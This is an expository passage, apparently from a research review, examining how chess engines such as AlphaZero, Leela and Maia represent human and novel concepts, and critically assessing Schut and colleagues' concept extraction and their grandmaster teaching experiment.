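Whether a concept fades with depth seems to depend on the concept. Hammersborg and Strümke observed that Leela networks represent pawn concepts more strongly in earlier layers, and three of the six concepts in the Chess960 study concern pawns. AlphaZero represents the simple count of material more strongly in later layers, and the same is true of the concepts in the Go commentary that Tomlin and colleagues studied.

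The evidence mostly suggests that human concepts don't fade during training. McGrath et al. and Hammersborg and Strümke both found that most concepts became easier to decode as the networks improved. The exceptions were a few of Stockfish's functions in AlphaZero's late layers.

Even when a linear probe's score really declines, the network may still hold the information. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) showed this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the position from them. During training, they probed the 32 numbers for whether White had a queen and whether that queen was on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined, while both facts could still be decoded from the reconstruction with accuracy that was either rising or already at 100%.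 The network computes the reconstruction from the 32 numbers alone, so they must still have contained the information in a form the linear probe couldn't read. A neural probe, also fitted to a large set of positions, followed the true trend much better.

Pálsson and Björnsson call this setup somewhat contrived, and a large chess network can represent information with far more than 32 numbers. But the same thing could happen between layers, and it would look exactly like a concept fading.

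### A network with adjustable skill

Some networks that imitate human players take a player's rating as an input, so researchers can change the skill level without changing the network's parameters. *Maia-2* (2024) probes one such network, trained on Lichess games, on 500,000 positions at different skill settings. Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to decode as the setting rose, while concepts close to the rules, such as having two bishops or being able to capture a queen, stayed about equally decodable.

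Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked a different question, namely which layers matter at each skill setting. He used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads. Monroe and colleagues designed Maia-3 so that each rating $k$ becomes a mixture of two learned vectors,

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000},$$

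which the network receives along with the contents of each square. A rating of 700 gives 14% of the strong vector, and a rating of 2500 gives half.

Litman removed one head's output at a time and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. He did this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

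$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell} .$$

If layers 2 and 6 had equal effects and the others had none, the centre of mass would be 4. Tripling the effect of layer 6 would move it to 5.

The moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. The computation behind blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network's probability of playing them fell, so the shift doesn't only reflect growing confidence in a good move.

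A head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rose. At 2500, these two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them, in layer 5, seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece. The other, in layer 7, has a similar but more diffuse pattern that Litman found harder to explain.

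Greater reliance on deeper layers can mean greater use of a human concept, since the layer 5 head appears to detect forks, which beginners' books cover. This result and the Chess960 study therefore do not together show that strong play is alien. Litman also compares the shift to research showing that human experts plan further ahead. The comparison is doubtful because layers do not correspond to moves, and the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one.

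Neither experiment can establish how superhuman players represent concepts, because both networks learned from human moves and a higher setting makes them imitate stronger human players. Litman also measured only the influence of attention heads, not whether concepts could be decoded.

### Comparing engines of different strength

No published study appears to test whether the decodability of human concepts varies with Elo rating across several engines. The closest studies each compare two systems. Tomlin and colleagues found that most Go terms were slightly easier to predict from the superhuman ELF OpenGo than from an amateur-level network, but the two networks also differed in design, training and input. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, handwritten concepts explained much less of Stockfish's neural evaluation than of its weaker handwritten one, which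 is expected because the handwritten evaluation consists of those concepts.

In tests for *Maia-2*, versions of Leela labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 chose the same move as human players 44.5%, 43.6% and 44.0% of the time. The stronger versions matched human moves about as often as the weakest one. This is indirect evidence about their concepts, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons.

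Human concepts also remain useful to very strong engines. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's neural network without any positions in which only one side had the bishop pair, and these versions were about 22 Elo points weaker. Leaving out positions in which only one side had a queen lowered the rating by 32 points, while leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a deliberately useless concept, made no significant difference. Probes decoded the bishop pair and the less important knight pair about equally well, so a comparison of engines would need to measure how much each one uses a concept as well as how decodable it is.

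A decisive experiment would need two series of networks. In the first, the networks would vary in size but share the same training data. Ruoss and colleagues have trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, which rate 2025, 2259 and 2299 in their tournament, though more sizes, spaced further apart, would be better. The second series would consist of copies of a self-play network saved during training, which vary in strength but not in size. Leela's developers have published such copies for networks with AlphaZero's design. If concepts faded in only one series, size or training would be a likelier cause than strength.

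Researchers would then probe every layer of every network for the same concepts, using the same large set of positions. For a network $e$ and a concept $c$, the score could be

$$A_c(e) = \max_\ell\left[\,s_{c,\ell}(e) - s_{c,\ell}(e_0)\,\right],$$

where $s_{c,\ell}$ is the probe's score in layer $\ell$ and $e_0$ is an untrained network of the same design. Taking the best layer prevents a concept from counting as lost just because the last layers discard it. Wider networks give probes more activations to work with, so the researchers would need to reduce all of them to the same number. They would also need neural probes, in case stronger networks store concepts in a nonlinear form, and interventions to measure how much each concept affects the choice of move.

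If concepts fade as players get stronger, the probe score $A_c(e)$ should fall as Elo rises in both series, for both linear and neural probes, and intervening on the concepts should affect the moves less. If only the linear scores fall, the networks still encode the concepts, but in a less linear form. If scores fall only for concepts defined by crude formulas, such as Stockfish's king safety, that would suggest that stronger networks represent a better version of the same idea. Researchers could check this by having strong players label the positions.

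The networks' ratings would have to come from games played without search. Search makes a player stronger but doesn't change the network's activations for any position, so it can't make a concept in the network fade.

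## How were concepts without human names extracted from AlphaZero?

To find concepts that nobody had named, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search rankings of lines of play instead of human labels. Any pattern in the network's activations that the better lines share may be one reason AlphaZero chooses them. McGrath and colleagues had also worked without labels when they split activations into recurring patterns, but those patterns described single positions. Schut and colleagues compared whole sequences of positions because they wanted concepts that motivate a plan, which they call dynamic concepts.

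### From disagreements to candidate vectors

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) began with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61 points in 100 games. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions' policies ranked different moves first, because these differences might reflect something the stronger version had learned late in training. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of the study, reports 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games. A disagreement does not always point to a new idea, since the two moves may be equally good.

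The researchers ran AlphaZero's search from each position and contrasted the line it preferred with weaker lines from the same search, which had a lower value or fewer visits. They ignored pairs of lines that were about equal on both measures, because AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary. Some weaker lines branched off at the first move and others later.

Let $z_t^+$ be one layer's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a weaker line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

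$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde T .$$

The vector $v$ must score the preferred line at least as high as every weaker line at every step, while keeping the total weight $\|v\|_1$ as small as possible. As with the linear probes for named concepts, keeping the total small pushes most of the individual weights to zero. $T$ is the length of the preferred line, and $\tilde T = T - 5$ is the last step at which a weaker line can branch off.

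A layer with only two activations shows how this works. Suppose the search compares two lines, each two moves long:

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Weaker line, step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Weaker line, step 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first activation is 2 higher in the preferred line at both steps. The second is 3 higher at step 1 but 1 lower at step 2. If the preferred line has to win by at least 1 point each time, the constraints are

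$$2v_1 + 3v_2 \ge 1, \qquad 2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1 .$$

The vectors (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2) both satisfy the two constraints, but the first has a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.8. A vector that used only the second activation would fail, because its weight would have to be positive at step 1 and negative at step 2. The solution is (0.5, 0), and the candidate concept is whatever the first activation represents.

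The published formula does not include the margin of 1. Without a margin, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible weight, so the actual calculation must exclude that vector somehow.

Schut and colleagues distinguish plans that increase a concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces, from preventive plans that avoid one, such as the loss of a piece. They reverse the inequality for preventive plans, which only flips the sign of the vector, so they can't tell from the calculation whether AlphaZero is pursuing one thing or avoiding its opposite.

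A more serious difficulty is that one position provides too little data to identify a single vector in a layer with 16,384 activations. If the preferred line is ten moves long, there are at most about 60 constraints, which a great many vectors satisfy. The smallest of these vectors never needs more nonzero weights than there are constraints, so it may depend on a few activations that happen to differ in that position. Contrasting the preferred line with several weaker ones reduces this risk, but the method relies mainly on later filters to remove vectors that fit by accident.

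### Tests on concepts with names

Before searching for new concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on concepts that already had labels. They derived the constraints from positions known to contain the concept, then checked whether the resulting vector also worked on positions not used to find it. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, average test accuracy was 0.99 for the presence of particular pieces, 0.92 for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite and 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts.

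The result for pieces is the least informative, because the input already lists them. Strategic themes are still easy to separate at the end of AlphaZero's main body, whereas Lomasov and colleagues had found that such themes became hard to decode near the output of another chess network. The two studies used different networks and tests, but the comparison is evidence against a general rule that strategic concepts disappear in late layers.

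The scores for Stockfish's concepts varied widely around their average. Schut and colleagues reported in 2023 that some scored 0.3 or below, so the vectors for those concepts did not generalize to new positions. The method can therefore fail even when people have supplied the labels, and a failure is harder to notice without them.

The 2023 version also describes concept amplification, in which Schut and colleagues shifted the network's activations towards a concept vector. The network solved more puzzles with the shift than without it, so the vectors affect its choice of move as well as describing its activations. It is less certain that the improvement comes from the named concept. A vector for one theme may partly point towards a general preference for active moves, which would help with many puzzles, as steering away from safety did in Leela.

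### Can another network learn the concept?

The first filter tests whether a candidate vector is useful beyond the position it came from. Schut and colleagues searched for each candidate's prototypes, which are other positions where the preferred line scores at least as high along the vector as a weaker line at every step. Even a meaningless vector will have some prototypes by chance. If each of ten steps were an independent coin toss, one position in 1,024 would qualify, and the real share would be higher because successive positions in a line resemble each other. But learning from some of these chance matches should help little with the others.

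The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero. To make sure it did not already know the concept, the team chose the latest copy whose top move matched the fully trained network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student's policy $\pi_s$ to imitate the teacher's policy $\pi_t$ by reducing

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \sum_m \pi_t(m \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(m \mid x)}{\pi_s(m \mid x)} ,$$

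where $m$ stands for a move in position $x$. The sum is zero when the two policies are identical. The student received only positions and the teacher's move probabilities, never the concept vector. Its score was the share of test prototypes on which its top move matched the teacher's.

In the published examples, the student is a copy of AlphaZero saved after 16,000 training iterations. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it matched the teacher as often as AlphaZero did after roughly 10,000 to 250,000 more iterations of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less.

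This comparison shows that the prototypes are good teaching material, but not that students learned one particular concept from them. Even when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes did better than those trained on random positions. The prototypes may be more instructive in general, for example because they more often contain a single clearly best move. Training students on the prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter control, since both sets would have been selected in the same way.

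The students were also weak players. In McGrath and colleagues' study, AlphaZero's estimates of what the pieces are worth were still crude after 16,000 training steps. A student at that level has a lot of ordinary chess to learn, and learning it may account for some of the student's progress on the prototypes.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the 20% threshold for choosing a student, so the removed candidates may include concepts that weak copies had already learned, as well as vectors from which students learned nothing.

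### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that human chess already contains. It builds on a comparison that Schut and colleagues made to decide which layers to search. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and on positions from grandmaster games, then calculated the rank of each set's activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe all the activations. For example, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

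| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more independent directions than human games, a difference of about 5%, so at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's games are missing from the human games. Schut and colleagues treat the number of independent directions, called the rank, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. They chose layers 19 and 23 for their search.

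AlphaZero's games might have a higher rank just because their positions are more varied. Schut and colleagues reply that the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But the input rank reflects only variety in where individual pieces are placed, not in how they are combined. Two sets of positions can have the same pieces on the same squares equally often but combine them very differently, and the network's later layers respond to combinations. Greater variety could therefore still be the cause. Comparing the ranks of two samples of human games, say from different eras, would also help. If they often differed by 400, the gap between AlphaZero and people would mean little.

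### The novelty score

To score a single concept, Schut and colleagues extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of games, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from $k$ directions of each set. With $h_i$ for the directions from human games and $a_i$ for those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\|^2 .$$

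The first term is the error in the best reconstruction of the vector from human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better.

In a two-dimensional example, the concept vector is (1, 0) and each set contains one direction, (0.6, 0.8) for human games and (0.8, 0.6) for AlphaZero's. The best reconstruction of the concept has an error of 0.64 using the human direction and 0.36 using AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28, so the concept counts as novel even though human games capture part of it.

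The team accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter.

Out of 1,000 candidates, the teachability filter would remove 976. The novelty filter would remove six or seven of the remaining 24, leaving about 17. The concepts shown to the grandmasters were among those that passed both filters.

Candidates could be rejected for several reasons, so the 1.7% that survived does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. Each candidate is a vector from an optimisation that can produce accidental results, so many of the rejected ones probably never were concepts. Others may have been real but already familiar to the student. Still others may have been real but too complicated for the student to learn from a small set of examples. This last group matters most for legibility, but the first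 filter removes it, and its size is unknown. Schut and colleagues selected the surviving concepts for being teachable, so these can show that some unnamed concepts in AlphaZero are accessible to another learner, but not how common such concepts are.

The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design and from the same training, so it probably represents positions much as its teacher does. People may represent them differently, so a concept that is easy for the student to learn could be hard for a grandmaster, or the reverse.

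### Is a novel concept unknown to people?

Schut and colleagues describe novelty in their study's summary as information "not present in human chess games". This is a weaker property than being unknown to people.

Game records show the moves players chose but not the ideas they considered. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, argues that people often know a concept and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something in the calculation. Such a concept would rarely appear in human games, so the novelty score would count it as AlphaZero's own even though human players already knew it.

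A concept's novelty score also depends on the sample of human games. Players have recorded millions of games, so a sample of some 17,000 positions may miss a plan that strong players know but seldom use. A larger sample would then lower the score, even though human knowledge had not changed.

The comparison also favours AlphaZero's games because every candidate vector comes from positions in them. Directions from the same games are likely to describe the vector better, whether or not the concept is familiar. Nearly three quarters of the candidates that reached this filter passed it. They may have passed because they are novel, or because they came from AlphaZero's games. One way to check would be to extract vectors for familiar concepts, such as control of space, from the same games and score their novelty. If most of these passed too, the score would be weak evidence of whether people already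 know a concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as a sacrifice or a long-term structural weakness, but write that it can still be novel in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces. They measure novelty with a numerical score because judging it by eye is subjective. The score is objective in that anyone with the same data would get the same number, but the claim that people don't know a concept still needs evidence from people.

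### What the method would miss

The optimisation can find only concepts that correspond to a direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore miss nonlinear concepts. Linear probes missed disc colour in Othello-GPT for the same reason.

The preference for sparse vectors excludes other concepts. A sparse vector may cover only a few squares, so it could represent an attack on one particular square but not the same attack one file to the left. This may also have been a problem for the linear probes of pawn concepts. In the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) found that concept vectors in image classifiers depend on location. A vector for stripes changed according to where the stripes had been in the pictures. Schut also found that vectors become entangled. When red shapes and triangles appeared together more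 often in the training images, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" grew more alike, and red then seemed important for recognising striped triangles. These findings come from image classifiers, but AlphaZero's games also contain many similar associations.

Entanglement makes the third assumption, that one concept explains each plan, more doubtful. If AlphaZero chooses a line because it both gains space and protects the king, the optimisation may return a mixture of the two concepts or only the one that needs less weight. Schut and colleagues describe this as a limitation and suggest studying how several concepts combine in a plan.

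The constraints also require the preferred line to score at least as high as the weaker ones at every step, so the method suits advantages that appear early and last. A plan that accepts a worse position for several moves to improve it later would fail the constraints for the quantity it is meant to improve. A concept that represents the future benefit from the beginning could still pass, but only if the network already predicts that far ahead.

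No one has independently repeated the whole procedure, since AlphaZero's network and games are not public. The nearest attempt, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), applied the contrast between preferred and weaker lines to Leela. Poupart used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into sparse features. Its input combined Leela's activations for a line's starting position with those for a later position in the same line. Training divided the features into two groups, one for what the preferred and weaker lines have in common and the other for what distinguishes them.

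If the second group of features had captured the reasons for Leela's choices, a linear probe using them should have been able to tell preferred lines from weaker ones. On new data, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.57. A probe using the features that the lines were supposed to share scored almost as high, at 0.54. Random guessing would score 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common.

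Poupart's probe used one rule for all positions, while Schut and colleagues look for a separate vector for each plan and discard nearly all of them, so this result does not refute their work. It does suggest that any general signal for "good plan" would be hard to read from the activations. The few features Poupart selected to interpret by hand seemed to concern two familiar ideas, the protection of pieces and threats by rooks. The choice of weaker lines may also affect what such methods find, but Poupart left open how much.

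### Linking new concepts to named ones

A vector that passes both filters still has no human-readable meaning. To get an idea of what each vector represents, Schut and colleagues fitted a graph whose nodes are the new concepts and the named concepts from Stockfish and the Strategic Test Suite. The links are directed, can be positive or negative, and have greater weight if two concepts are strongly related and often occur together.

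Schut and colleagues' main example is a concept whose prototypes involve quiet moves that improve the placement of White's pieces. The concept has a positive link to White's space, but the link from space back to the concept is negative. They explain that the plan gains space, which is easier when White starts with little. The concept also has positive links in both directions with recapturing, perhaps because the plan wins material back later.

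These interpretations fit the example positions, but a different pattern of signs could have been explained just as sensibly. For instance, a positive link from space to the new concept might have meant that White needs room to carry out the plan. Schut and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 29% of the possible links are present in the full graph, so a new concept will usually have many neighbours that could be used to explain it. Links to the Stockfish concepts that scored 0.3 or below provide little information, because those vectors do not reliably represent the concepts they are named after.

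The graph could also make new concepts look more familiar than they are, because it describes each one only by its relations to ideas that already have names and omits anything else in the vector. Schut and colleagues present the graph as a starting point and note that a truly new concept may need a new word.

People could also show that they understand a concept without naming it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes giving a person new board positions and asking them to predict whether a machine concept is present. With AlphaZero's vectors, the answers would be easy to mark, since one can calculate whether a position meets the constraints. This test would separate recognizing a concept from finding the right move, two abilities that the teachability filter combines. The student network had to find AlphaZero's move, and it could have done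 so without recognizing which positions the concept applies to.

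## Did grandmasters learn the concepts AlphaZero taught them?

Four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its solutions to similar puzzles, but the experiment cannot show that they learned the particular concepts behind those moves. Schut and colleagues ran the experiment as the last step of their study, using concepts they had already filtered for teachability and novelty.

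### The three phases

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, and Hou is a former women's world champion. Gukesh won the world title in 2024, after the experiment, and Vachier-Lagrave has been world champion in blitz (very fast chess).

In the first phase, each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and gave the move they would play. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and a few variations. In the third, they solved four new puzzles for each of the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided each concept's puzzles between the first and third phases and asked the players to describe their thinking throughout.

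A player with three concepts solved 12 puzzles before the teaching phase and 12 after it. The published total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player evidently counts the first set twice, because players saw those puzzles again, with solutions, during the teaching phase.

The grandmasters got no names or descriptions of the concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Schut and colleagues left out verbal explanations because they might have been wrong or misleading. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, co-author Kim (2023) said this approach relied heavily on the players' ability to "connect the dots".

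Top players have little time, and the team wanted to try as many concepts as possible, so each grandmaster worked on a different set. The experiment covered 13 concepts, each taught to only one grandmaster.

### The scores

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
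| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6 percentage points, which fits 7 correct answers out of 16 (44%), not 7 out of 15. The discrepancy hardly affects the total. Schut and colleagues published the scores anonymously, so readers can't match them to the four named grandmasters.

All four players improved. If nobody had learned anything and each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16. Nearly half of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first grandmaster. The other three together went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, which could fairly easily happen by chance.

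Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 11/13, or about 0.85 puzzles out of four. They report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with other concepts. If $d_i$ is the change for concept $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change, it is

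$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{13}(d_i - \bar d)^2}{13 \times 12}} .$$

The published counts are not compatible with a standard error of 0.12. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and the 13 changes add up to 11. Their spread is smallest if both falls were by one puzzle, five of the rises were by two and the other three were by one, and even then the standard error is 0.32.

With that figure, the gain is still unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles per concept, and it would be wider if the changes were less even. Schut and colleagues write that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions. They describe theirs as a proof of concept and, in their summary, as a "preliminary human study".

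### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for one concept, then solved two of four new ones after being taught it. Schut and colleagues use this concept as their main example of successful learning, and show two of the first four puzzles.

In the first puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster played 9.Be3, moving a bishop to the square e3, which follows the usual opening advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, moving the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal. Black can attack it there by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

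The position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black has had a free pawn move. But that move weakens the shelter of Black's king, which soon castles to that side.

The weakness becomes decisive in one of AlphaZero's continuations. White's queen captures a pawn on d4, and a black knight moves to g4, which opens a line for Black's bishop to attack the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, plus the pawn on d4.

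Players usually sacrifice a queen for something immediate, such as checkmate. Here White gets no immediate reward and keeps developing pieces against a vulnerable king. The bishop's detour decides whether the sacrifice works, because according to Schut and colleagues, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives another reason for the detour. If White plays 9.Be3 at once, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and then advance a pawn to f5 with a good position. That advance is weaker with a pawn on h6, so White benefits even if Black avoids the queen sacrifice.

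In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and is better placed if White later pushes a pawn to b4. That push looks dangerous because White's king is on b1, directly behind the pawn. In AlphaZero's line, Black moves both rooks to the far side of the board. White then pushes the pawn to b4, and Black's queen captures it with check. Four moves later, White also gives up a knight for a pawn. In return, White gains space and opens lines at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the b4 plan "not natural".

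This comment shows that the player could follow AlphaZero's reasoning once the moves were on the board. In other comments, grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also complicated and hard to spot. The comments are good evidence that the solutions made sense to the grandmasters. But finding such a move in a new position is harder than appreciating it afterwards, and only the third phase tested whether they could find one.

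Five of the 13 concepts showed no improvement, and Kim acknowledged that none of the experts learned some of the concepts. Each phase had four puzzles, so a score could stay flat despite real learning if the second set was harder. Schut and colleagues mention that overthinking may also have affected performance.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group. Schut and colleagues trained copies of the student networks on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters studied and solved only prototypes. Their improvement could therefore have come from the concepts, from greater familiarity with AlphaZero's style, or from practice with this type of puzzle.

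General familiarity with the puzzles could raise a grandmaster's score even if the grandmaster learned no particular concept. Suppose a grandmaster considers three moves in every puzzle, one natural and two unusual, and AlphaZero's choice is always one of the unusual ones. Before the teaching, the grandmaster picks the natural move and scores 0%. If the grandmaster then learns from the solutions that the natural move is usually wrong, and picks one of the two unusual moves at random, the score rises to 50% on average. Real puzzles are not this simple, but the first grandmaster's rise from 0% to 42% would fit this pattern.

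Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players already search for such moves routinely, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This is reasonable for ordinary analysis, but the second phase also showed the grandmasters what kind of answer this set of puzzles tends to have, which they could not have learned from experience.

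Previous familiarity with AlphaZero is less of a problem. Kramnik, for instance, had reviewed its games as a co-author with McGrath and colleagues. Such experience would have helped in the first phase too, so it can't by itself explain an improvement between the phases.

Neither phase had a systematic advantage in puzzle difficulty, because the team allocated the puzzles at random. One set could still easily have been harder than the other, since the team did not match them for difficulty and used only four puzzles per concept. Such differences add noise to the scores, which the standard error calculated from the spread between concepts already reflects.

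The scoring is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. A player could find the move for the wrong reason, or understand the idea and prefer another good move. AlphaZero's move may also be a poor choice for a person. After the queen sacrifice, White has to play accurately for a long time with less material, and a grandmaster who doubts they can do this over the board has good reason to choose 9.Be3. Schut and colleagues note that people play to beat particular opponents, who have limited strength, time and energy, while AlphaZero learned to play optimally.

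In an experiment with 20 players from local chess clubs, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compares advice that assumes perfect play afterwards with advice that accounts for how people are likely to continue. A similar distinction would be useful in scoring the grandmasters, since their agreement with AlphaZero measures how well they imitate it, which may differ from how much better they would play.

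The choice of concepts also limits the conclusion. The filters had removed nearly all the candidates, and Kim said that Schut then checked the rest by hand to make sure they were not "silly". The improvement on eight of 13 concepts therefore comes from a carefully selected set.

Kim considers the result remarkable because coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new thing. But if a new idea normally takes that long to learn, it would be surprising for a grandmaster to learn one from four unlabelled examples, and a quick adjustment to the style of the puzzles becomes a more likely explanation. The study did not include a later test, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

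### New concepts or new weightings?

Even if the grandmasters learned something specific, it may not have been a new concept. Provoking a weakness, sacrificing material and gaining space are all familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues attribute the novelty to how AlphaZero combines and applies them. They suggest that human players have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a given position, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Kim adds that AlphaZero doesn't follow the rule of moving each piece only once in the opening, for example when it moves the bishop to g5 and then back to e3.

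The difference between a new concept and a new weighting is easier to see in a simple model of how a player evaluates a position:

$$V = \sum_i w_i c_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, c_i c_j .$$

Each $c_i$ is a familiar concept, such as material or king safety, and $w_i$ is its weight. The second sum lets the importance of one concept depend on another. A player can learn a new weighting, which changes the $w$'s, or a new concept, which adds another $c$.

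The bishop move can be described without adding to the list. A pawn on h6 is usually a small weakness, but here it turns a losing queen sacrifice into a good one. A strong interaction between king safety and material would account for this. McGrath and colleagues independently found that late in training, AlphaZero's evaluation gave less weight to material and more to king safety.

However, many accepted chess concepts are also combinations of simpler ones. A fork, for example, is two simultaneous attacks by one piece. Players treat it as a concept because it recurs in many positions and they can recognise it as a unit. By that standard, AlphaZero's combinations of familiar ideas could be new concepts, provided that people can recognise them in new positions.

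The concept shared by the two puzzles in the published example is hard to identify. In the discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader could not find a common theme. Another guessed that it was sacrificing material to create space around the enemy king, and the blog's author described the concept as a mixture of easier ones. Schut and colleagues describe it as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice, but concede that it may not be clear what unites the examples. A grandmaster might still recognise the pattern without being able to name it, as players often do, but two correct answers out of four are too few to show that this happened.

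A third possibility, which *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* favours, is that the grandmasters knew the ideas and weighted them sensibly but missed a move in their calculations. A player considering 9.Bg5 may stop calculating after seeing that Black's knight can attack the queen, and so not notice that White can safely give up the queen. If so, the teaching could have helped by showing the players which lines to calculate further.

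The grandmasters' notes on their thinking could help distinguish these explanations. A player who never considered AlphaZero's move may lack the concept, while one who considered and rejected it either miscalculated or judged the resulting position differently. Schut and colleagues published some of the notes but withheld the individual solutions to protect the players' privacy.

The distinction also affects how to interpret priming. If AlphaZero is stronger partly because it gives less weight to material, then a grandmaster who becomes more willing to sacrifice has learned something real from it, even if that willingness is general. But the player also needs to know when a sacrifice works. Someone who merely sacrifices more often would find more of AlphaZero's moves in these puzzles but lose more games elsewhere.

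### A decisive experiment

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the grandmaster experiment. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems in AI safety, criticises the extraction method for seeming "highly specific to AlphaZero", but reports without reservation that experts were taught the concepts. Other researchers could test that claim without access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used.

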